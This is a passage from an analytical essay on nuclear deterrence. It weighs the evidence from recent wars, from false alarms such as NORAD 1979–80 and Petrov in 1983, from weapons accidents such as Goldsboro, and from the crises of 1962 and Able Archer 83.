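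| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Limited fighting | Attacks on a nuclear state's own bases | Both predictions held |

**Wars against nuclear states.** According to Avey's *Tempting Fate*, states without nuclear weapons fought 19 wars among themselves between 1945 and 2010, and 16 against nuclear states. Pairs of states with one nuclear member are about a tenth as common as pairs with none, so they have fought roughly eight times as often per pair. Part of the reason must be that nuclear states include the world's strongest powers, which get involved in more disputes.

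Wilson concentrates on two attacks in Part 3 of his series. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although the press had reported that Israel had nuclear weapons. Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Defenders of deterrence usually argue that both attacks were on occupied or distant territory, and that nuclear weapons protect only vital interests. Wilson replies that if Britain's weapons could not protect its own islands, it is hard to see how American weapons can protect Japan or Germany.

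American troops stationed in those countries partly weaken his objection, because an attacker would have to kill Americans from the start. But China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons of its own. The 1973 war also poses a problem for the vital-interests defence. Jervis notes that Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights, and that Israel had no reason to be confident the Syrians would stop there.

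Avey takes a middle position, in which nuclear weapons limit how states fight more reliably than they prevent war. He finds that non-nuclear governments that fought nuclear states often took the opponent's arsenal into account, and tried to fight in ways that would not make its use worthwhile. A weak state can do this more easily than a strong one, because it poses less danger to its opponent. Avey therefore expects that in most such wars the nuclear state will also be much stronger in conventional forces.

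The Kargil war began when Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. A war so soon after the 1998 nuclear tests would have surprised a strict deterrence theorist, but not a believer in the stability-instability paradox. India did not cross the line in return, and scholars disagree about why. S. Paul Kapur quotes India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly finds this unconvincing because the Indian public was angry and an election was coming, and he infers that Pakistan's arsenal deterred India. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the two accounts and think the available evidence is not enough to choose between them.

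**Ukraine.** Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one was serious. In September 2022, with his troops in retreat, President Putin promised to use every available weapon to defend Russia's territory and added that this was not a bluff. American intelligence agencies told President Biden that the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons could be as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines collapsed and Crimea was at risk. A month later Putin denied having threatened anything. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson that November without using a nuclear weapon.

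Ukraine kept fighting, as Wilson would expect, and Western countries kept arming it. As deterrence theorists would expect, NATO did not send troops into the war. Some commentators complain that Russian threats also made Western governments too cautious in supporting Ukraine. Mueller could answer that NATO had good reasons to avoid even a conventional war with Russia. The case therefore does not settle his dispute with Jervis.

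India's 2025 strikes on Pakistani bases went well beyond what would be expected if nuclear weapons made states cautious, although both governments then contained the fighting. President Trump said afterwards that the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict, but Indian and Pakistani analysts cited by Perkovich found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. The two governments may have been so aware of the nuclear danger that neither needed to mention it, or nuclear weapons may have restrained them less than the prospect of losses in a longer conventional war.

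### What would change minds

The strongest evidence against Mueller's position would be archival records showing that Soviet leaders wanted to invade Western Europe, expected to win a conventional war, and dropped the idea for fear of nuclear weapons. Decades of restraint by a great power that openly wanted more territory would also be evidence against it, since satisfaction with the status quo could not explain that restraint. China's restraint over Taiwan is a possible example, but an invasion across 130 kilometres of sea would be daunting even without nuclear weapons.

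The strongest evidence against deterrence theory would be a long war between two nuclear states that killed tens of thousands of people. Cabinet records from 1999 or 2025 could also count against it if they showed that Indian leaders limited the fighting for diplomatic or military reasons and gave little thought to Pakistan's arsenal.

Better statistical evidence will take much longer to collect. Clauset calculated that even if there had been no large wars after 2003, his test would have needed most of this century to confirm that the world had become more peaceful. The war in Ukraine has already caused far more than 26,625 battle deaths, enough to count as a large war.

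## How close did false alarms and weapons accidents come?

Evidence of how often a nuclear war nearly began by mistake has to come from individual false alarms and accidents, because war statistics cannot show it. The United States has declassified many of its records, but what the public knows about Soviet and Russian incidents depends heavily on interviews.

Five false alarms and two weapons accidents show how much these incidents differ. The questions about each are what failed, what stopped the incident and which barriers were still in place.

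### How the American system sorted its alarms

Most American alarms reached only a few duty officers. Around 1980, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, assessed missile warnings with three other command posts. They used three levels of conference call, each bringing in more senior people. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted the calls from January 1979 to June 1980.

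| Type of call | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

NORAD had never held a call of the last kind. Of the four threat assessments, one followed a real Soviet training launch on an unusual track, and another began when a radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine's missile. That alarm woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He called it "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The other two were the well-known alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

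The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. In March 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that there had been seven since 1960, and that each time NORAD's commander had no confidence that an attack was under way. Brzezinski's memo, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), still concluded that the command and warning system was "not in the best shape".

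### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The radar station at Thule in Greenland began work on 30 September 1960. Five days later it reported the rising moon as a possible missile attack.

The radar could detect missiles about 3,000 miles away, so an echo from a missile would return within about a thirtieth of a second. The moon is some 80 times farther away, and its echoes took more than two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the late echoes looked like quick echoes from something much closer. The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had considered the moon.

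Accounts of the reaction differ widely. Wright writes that the system gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent, and that some sources describe calm checking while others describe a sense of panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" spreading across the continent and bombers poised on runways. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret Pentagon-sponsored history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States unlikely.

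The warning system offered little protection against this error because the other two radar stations had not opened and the first operational warning satellite was more than ten years away. However, the United States still relied mainly on bombers, which commanders could launch on an uncertain warning and then recall. A mistaken reaction would probably have put nuclear-armed aircraft in the air, where they might have crashed, but it could have been reversed. The same error would have been more dangerous a few years later, when missiles made up more of the force.

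### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the attack looked, with missiles apparently heading for command centres, bomber bases and missile silos. The data came from a simulated attack and had somehow entered the live warning display.

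NORAD's November 1979 false alarm began when a simulation crossed into the live system during a software test on its main computer. Engineers could not reproduce the fault, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

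Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a secret memo, which Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. For instance, the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The warning satellites showed no launches either. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference concluded that the attack was not real.

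By then NORAD had sent up fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar account. But Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. The memo is the better evidence because, although Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, a false statement to the president on so simple a point would have been easy to expose.

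The main barriers were independent in this case. The false data entered the system downstream of the sensors, so the sensors could still show that no attack was coming. The president and the launch crews would also have had to act before anything irreversible happened.

Soviet officers might have seen American forces preparing and responded by preparing their own, a danger the United States could not control. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, found insulting. Shulman also wrote that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

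### A 46-cent chip, 1980

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, gives the sequence:

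| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | Its bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
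| 33 | The bomber alert ends |

The screens showed conflicting data, and the satellites and radars showed no launches. NORAD's screen never displayed the false numbers because it received its data by a different route. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, and that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. They concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war.

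Starting the engines was a precaution, because bombers caught on the ground would not survive an attack. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that the United States had kept armed bombers in the air at all times in earlier decades. Once it stopped, it had to raise the alert level of the bombers on the ground whenever a warning came in, even if the warning seemed unlikely to be real. The crews would have needed further orders to take off and additional orders to attack.

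Engineers installed a program to catch the error, but it missed the twos when they came back on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD added a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts only after this second alarm. It also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report.

### What Petrov decided in 1983

The most famous false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The satellite data showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors immediately, according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British research institute Chatham House. He told them instead that it was a false alarm.

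Petrov had no power to launch anything and could only decide what to report. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and his staff could not see any missile trails. He later said that sunlight reflecting off American territory had probably misled the satellite.

The General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to agree to a launch. Ground radars would also have shown no missiles, but they could not see over the horizon, and Lewis and colleagues say it took another 15 to 20 minutes to confirm that Petrov was right. They estimate that Soviet leaders had only eight to ten minutes to respond, so leaders who wanted to launch before the warheads landed might have had to decide without the radars. They could also have waited and relied on their submarines to retaliate. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that neither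 superpower would even have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. That may well be true, but Russia had an interest in presenting its safeguards as reliable.

The Soviet Union kept the incident secret. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the warning forces, confirmed the alarm in the 1990s. But the public knows Petrov's reasoning mainly from interviews he gave long afterwards, including the 2004 interviews that Lewis and colleagues quote. Those interviews cannot show what Andropov would have done if Petrov had reported differently.

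Relations between the superpowers were very tense that month because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The tension could have made a report of an attack more believable. But General Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet nuclear command specialist, described false alarms as frequent, so senior officers may have learned to distrust the satellites as well.

The error Petrov faced was more dangerous than the American ones of 1979 and 1980 because it arose in the sensor itself. American officers could check the raw data and see no sign of an attack, but Petrov's raw data were wrong.

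### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. An attack could plausibly begin with a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might blind Russia's radars before the main strike.

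Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews because of a communication failure between officials. The radar correctly detected a rocket. Within minutes, Russian officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

This alarm apparently reached a higher level of command than any of the others. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (IPS, 2019) notes that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating his mobile nuclear command system. If so, the warning had already passed most of the procedural barriers below the president. The remaining safeguards were his own judgement, the radar track and the fact that nobody expected a war with the United States. However, Yeltsin is a major source for the story, and he may have wanted to show that Russia's forces were alert. Opening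 a communications link to the president also falls far short of ordering a launch.

### Goldsboro and the BrahMos missile

Accidents with the weapons themselves raise a different question, because a bomb can explode without anybody deciding to use it.

In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The break-up released the bombs much as a crew would have in wartime, and one bomb's parachute opened and most of its arming sequence ran. It did not explode when it hit the ground because a switch that the crew controlled was still set to "safe".

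People have argued ever since about how many safety devices worked. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in the 1960s that five out of six had failed. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for much of the work on making the bomb safe, corrected him in a secret memo in 1969. Jones counted four devices and found that three gave no protection. He thought an electrical short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

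Another view is that counting the devices is misleading, because some of them were there to check that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, which it had. On this view they worked as designed, and so did the switch, which was meant to prevent an explosion that the crew had not authorised. Even so, only one barrier remained, and similar switches later failed, which suggests that it was not reliable.

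The second bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a field. Although searchers found its switch showing "armed", it was probably further from exploding than the first bomb, which landed intact. Engineers later concluded that the impact had turned the switch's indicator and broken its contacts, and that an essential battery had never started.

An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a catastrophe, but it would have started a war only if American commanders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated.

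In the other accident, on 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, its nuclear-armed neighbour. The missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India, which also has nuclear weapons, generally treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but Pakistani officers watching the missile on radar could not tell what it carried.

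India did not publicly acknowledge the launch for two days, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline to warn it. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but five months later its air force dismissed three officers, saying they had not followed standard procedures.

No Indian safeguard stopped the missile before it crossed the border. Pakistan's decision not to retaliate prevented a clash. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If Pakistan had replied with conventional weapons, several barriers to nuclear use would have remained. Those barriers might have been much weaker in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistani bases.

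### Two readings of the same record

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented nuclear use, often by disobeying protocol. Their 13 cases include no weapons accidents and only four false alarms from warning systems. The rest are mostly crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer. Pelopidas is one of the report's four authors, so it does not provide independent support for his argument about nuclear luck.

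The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 episodes, 12 of them technical incidents, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017), he argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. He rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and rejects the view that luck explains their outcome.

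Both sides agree that people behaved prudently, but they disagree about whether a state can rely on such prudence. Either side could cite the half-hour alarm of 3 June 1980 as evidence.

Tertrais sees the episode as a good example of a system working. A component failed and set off a warning, which trained officers checked against independent evidence and dismissed. Nobody had to be a hero or break a rule. The bomber crews took a limited precaution and then stood down.

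Other details could support the view of Lewis and colleagues. Strategic Air Command started its engines because of one faulty message line. A Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that arrived amid the false data. Brown told Carter he considered the situation very serious, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

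The former CIA director Robert Gates retold Brzezinski's account of the false alarm in a memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

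The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, as do Lewis and colleagues. June seems more likely because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and Lewis and colleagues give the first number as 220, the kind of figure a chip that changes zeros into twos would produce. If the story is accurate, one of the president's closest advisers nearly passed on a false warning that the command posts had already begun to reject. But it is a second-hand recollection, published 16 years after the event, and even if the adviser had called Carter, it would still have been up to Carter to ask whether the sensors agreed.

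Sagan warns that such alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis. The Soviet Union carried out 210 long-range missile tests in 1966 and 1967, according to Wainstein and colleagues. At that rate, a half-hour false alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of overlapping with a half-hour test flight, and most tests did not fly towards North America. A crisis is the greater worry because it can last for weeks.

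An earlier false warning offers a rare comparison with Petrov's case. Western intelligence had given Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, a telephone signal to warn of an imminent attack. After the KGB arrested him in 1962, the signal arrived in Moscow. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief there, guessed that the KGB had extracted the code and did not report the signal. The CIA's officer did report it, and his superiors made further checks. Neither decision led to war. This shows why one person's refusal to report an alarm is weak evidence that a report would have caused a war, although it does not prove that Soviet commanders would have been as careful in 1983.

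The declassified evidence on the three American false alarms better supports Tertrais. None came near a launch, and avoiding one never depended on disobedience. The Goldsboro accident, in which one unreliable switch was the last barrier to a nuclear explosion, is stronger evidence for the role of luck. The Petrov incident also supports that view, but to a lesser extent.

Lists of incidents can overstate or understate the danger. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* defines close calls broadly to avoid missing any, so some of the cases it lists may not have been dangerous. Bennett also expects the true number to be higher than the public one, because the people involved usually have reasons to hide their mistakes.

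### The incidents compared

| Incident | Cause | Error by machine or people? | What stopped it | Barriers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Machine, after a design oversight | Officers saw that the system predicted no impact points | Presidential decision; bombers that could be recalled |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Unsettled | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Attack conference, president, launch crews |
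| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | Machine | Sensors showed nothing and the screens disagreed | Attack conference, president, launch crews |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Sunlight that a satellite took for missiles | Machine | Petrov reported a false alarm | General Staff, Soviet leader, launch crews; radars if leaders waited |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Advance notice did not reach radar crews | People | The rocket flew away from Russia | President's decision, launch crews |
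| Goldsboro, 1961 | Bomber broke up in the air | Machine | A switch set to "safe" | None known against a nuclear explosion of the first bomb |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Mistakes during maintenance, according to India's inquiry | People | Pakistan did not retaliate | Several steps before nuclear use |

The division between machine and human failures is rough, because human decisions contributed to the machine failures. The designers of the Thule radar did not consider the moon, and officials made the 1979 alarm more likely by refusing NORAD a separate test computer.

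### Which archives could settle the disagreement

The most valuable closed records are probably Russian. The General Staff's logs for September 1983 could show whether the satellite warning also reached commanders automatically, how they reacted, and how often they had dismissed such warnings before. Petrov's decision mattered a great deal if they were preparing to wake Andropov, but much less than his reputation suggests if they were already treating the alarm as another satellite fault. Records from January 1995 could show what Yeltsin's advisers told him and whether any forces raised their alert level.

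On the American side, the National Security Archive was still seeking the Air Force's full report on the 1979 alarm when it published its collection in 2012. White House telephone logs might settle the date and timing of Brzezinski's call. In *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) also mentions a large Defense Department study, which could show how officials judged the danger. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Records of those failures would help show whether the repairs worked.

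India's inquiry findings and Pakistan's air defence records would show how close Pakistan came to firing back in 2022. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and warn against taking this lack of information as a sign of safety.

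## How close did the crises of 1962 and 1983 come?

Most of the false alarms came when few people expected a war, which made them easier to dismiss. In October 1962, officers on both sides had good reason to expect war. Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders expected war in November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

### Two leaders looking for a way out

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, a year after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October. He imposed a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and warned that military action might follow. More than 100,000 American combat troops assembled in southern Florida for a possible invasion.

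Neither leader was calm at first. According to Katzenstein, Kennedy's first reaction was "He can't do that to me", and Khrushchev flew into a rage and issued contradictory orders when he heard that a blockade was coming. Both then became more careful. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to think, whereas an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers at once. Soviet ships approaching the American line changed course. Kennedy's advisers argued for ten days without agreeing on whether to attack, and much of the American restraint was therefore his own. Khrushchev had to resist pressure from his ally Fidel Castro, who, Bennett notes, urged him to strike the United States if it invaded Cuba.

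On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders had made concessions, but because the promise about Turkey stayed secret, people could tell the story as a victory for American firmness. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the two countries had been eyeball to eyeball and the Soviet Union had blinked.

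The 1962 crisis fits deterrence theory only in part. The United States had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Katzenstein points out that this advantage should have stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to bomb them, but it did neither. Kennedy's caution fits Waltz's argument that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, but Khrushchev's gamble shows that a much larger threat may not prevent a crisis from starting. Schelling expected Khrushchev to be humiliated and could not understand the anxiety in the White House. Yet fear of losing control helped push both leaders to settle, much as Schelling's own theory of brinkmanship implies.

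### What neither leader controlled

On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's approval. Kennedy's advisers had earlier planned to bomb any site that shot down a plane, but he chose to wait.

The same day, another U-2, which was collecting radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had lost his way near the North Pole. Katzenstein writes that Soviet fighters were about to intercept the plane but held their fire when it corrected its course. The American fighters that took off from Alaska to protect Maultsby carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

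American intelligence also never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range Luna missiles, which Soviet troops could have fired at an invading army. Katzenstein reports that for several days at the height of the crisis, the Soviet commander in Cuba, not the leadership in Moscow, controlled these tactical weapons.

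This is the main reason McNamara later estimated that an invasion would almost certainly have led to nuclear war. But having the weapons did not make their use certain. One Soviet commander, Nikolai Beloborodov, described using them as "the beginning of the end" and thought only madmen could unleash a nuclear war. He might have been less sure if American troops had been about to overrun his position.

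### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear-armed torpedo. Extreme heat and equipment breakdowns made the voyage harder, according to the National Security Archive (2012). On 27 October American forces hunted one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear weapon. B-59's batteries ran down and it surfaced that night.

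Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit aboard, told the journalist Alexander Mozgovoy that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had nearly used the nuclear torpedo. Mozgovoy published the story in 1995. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard and gave his own account at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's account in English and compared it with others.

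| Witness | Where he was | His account |
|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, 1997 | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Searchlights and gunfire shocked and blinded Savitsky, who could have dived and assumed that war had begun; within minutes it became clear that nobody was attacking |
| Ryurik Ketov, 2012 | In command of another submarine | Savitsky ordered a dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo; Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him |
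| Orlov, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, but not witnesses to the exchange on the tower | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo |

In Ketov's version, luck and judgement both helped. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. The delay gave Arkhipov time to stop him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

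In an earlier version, the danger arose while the submarine was still underwater. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a report from a 2002 conference in Havana, Savitsky could not reach the Soviet general staff and ordered the torpedo made ready before the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov told him that the conditions for firing, which required a rupture of the hull, had not been met. Popular accounts often add a formal vote. According to The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, two officers' approval would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard.

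American deck logs record the chase, the practice charges and the surfacing, so those events are well established. Savitsky's order is less certain, though still probable. He had died before the 1997 conference, and Arkhipov, the only eyewitness to speak about the tower, used the word "nuclear" only when he referred to Mozgovoy's headline. Arkhipov thought the story defamed Soviet officers, which gave him a motive to play it down. The other men may have been repeating what they heard from one another.

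The commanders' draft report to Moscow, written in December 1962, does not mention the incident on B-59. It describes American harassment in detail and even says that a torpedo was fired at another of the submarines, so the omission looks deliberate. Arkhipov very likely helped to calm a frightened captain, but there is much less evidence that he cast the deciding vote against a nuclear launch.

### If one thing had gone differently in 1962

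If Kennedy had bombed the missile site that shot down Anderson, or if Soviet fighters had shot down Maultsby, Khrushchev or Kennedy would have faced a further provocation. Neither event would have started a nuclear war by itself, because both men would still have had to choose to escalate, and by 27 October both were looking for a way to stop.

A nuclear torpedo would have been much more dangerous. If Savitsky had got down the stairway, the torpedo crew would still have had to carry out his order, and they might have hesitated. After a launch, preventing further escalation would have depended on Kennedy's response to a nuclear attack on American ships. He had promised full retaliation for an attack on the United States or Latin America, but had made no such public promise about an attack at sea. He might have limited his response, though nobody can say how he would have judged an unexplained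 nuclear explosion hours after losing a plane.

An invasion of Cuba would have left the fewest barriers to the use of nuclear weapons. The best reason to wait was that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons, which Kennedy did not know. His decision to wait is still a good example of skill reducing the need for luck, because it kept those weapons out of any fighting.

Caution also limited the time in which something could go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each day of confrontation carried a 1 per cent chance that an uncontrolled event would lead to nuclear use. The total risk would be about 6 per cent over the six days between Kennedy's speech and the settlement, and about 26 per cent over a month. The leaders could have been skilful in ending the confrontation early and still lucky, because they had no control over a lost pilot or a submarine they could not contact.

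### What happened during Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It ended a larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe, followed by an all-out attack.

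The 1983 exercise had some new features. NATO had changed its message formats and procedures for moving to nuclear war, and its headquarters pretended to move forces from normal readiness through several stages to general alert. Relations were already poor after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner that September. The United States was also about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that some of them could strike Moscow with little warning.

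The idea that the 1983 exercise nearly led to war came largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He later said Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Its report stayed secret until 2015. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the report's evidence.

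By contrast, Miles (2020) draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* to argue that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent and never considered striking first.

| Evidence | The board's case for a real alarm | Miles's case against |
|---|---|---|
| Force movements | Air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert; helicopters moving nuclear weapons to the units that would use them | A limited alert, typical of reactions to large exercises, which ended on 9 November as the simulated nuclear strikes began |
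| Agents | Moscow told its agents to look for signs of a first strike | A well-placed East German spy at NATO reported no preparations for war |
| RYaN, the KGB's project to detect an attack | A major source of Soviet fear | An unfinished research project that few intelligence officers trusted |
| Interviews | More than 75, with American and British officials | Former Soviet officers and officials, most of whom denied that there was a war scare |
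| Soviet leadership | Key leaders believed that American military superiority might lead to a sudden attack | The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, did not discuss the exercise at its next two meetings |

### What the evidence supports

The force movements are the best evidence for the board's conclusion. Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for American air forces in Europe in 1983, described them in a 1989 memo reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in every regiment, which would have put at least 108 aircraft on 30-minute alert. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming equipment because the aircraft were unexpectedly out of balance. Perroots's analysts concluded the squadron was loading a set of weapons it had never carried before. A later intelligence report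 stated that the alert in Poland included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

CIA officials who reviewed the memo called the episode worrisome but noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had taken the same posture. Preparing front-line aircraft is a sensible precaution for an air force that is unsure what its opponent is doing, and does not by itself show that Moscow intended to attack.

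Miles's argument from timing is weaker than it first appears. If Soviet commanders relaxed just as NATO began to simulate nuclear strikes, they can't have been very worried about a surprise attack at that moment. But Perroots wrote that photographs from about 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert at one East German base, and the board dated the suspension of most Soviet flights to 4–10 November. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. Miles gives 7–11 November and a British intelligence report gave 2–11 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes the longer range.

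Miles is more convincing about RYaN. The KGB wanted to use computers to combine many small warning signs, such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the evacuation of museum collections. The board described a computer model with 40,000 weighted factors, whose estimate of Soviet power by 1984 was only 45 per cent of America's. Miles found that officials did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the main decisions about the project had not yet been made. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, thought the project was a waste of time.

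RYaN could still have added to Moscow's fears without a working computer, because KGB offices abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* (2021), one agent's efforts to learn about the exercise followed a year-old order to look for signs of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram from 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. He knew nothing about the Soviet air alert, so his account and the American intelligence on aircraft are at least separate sources.

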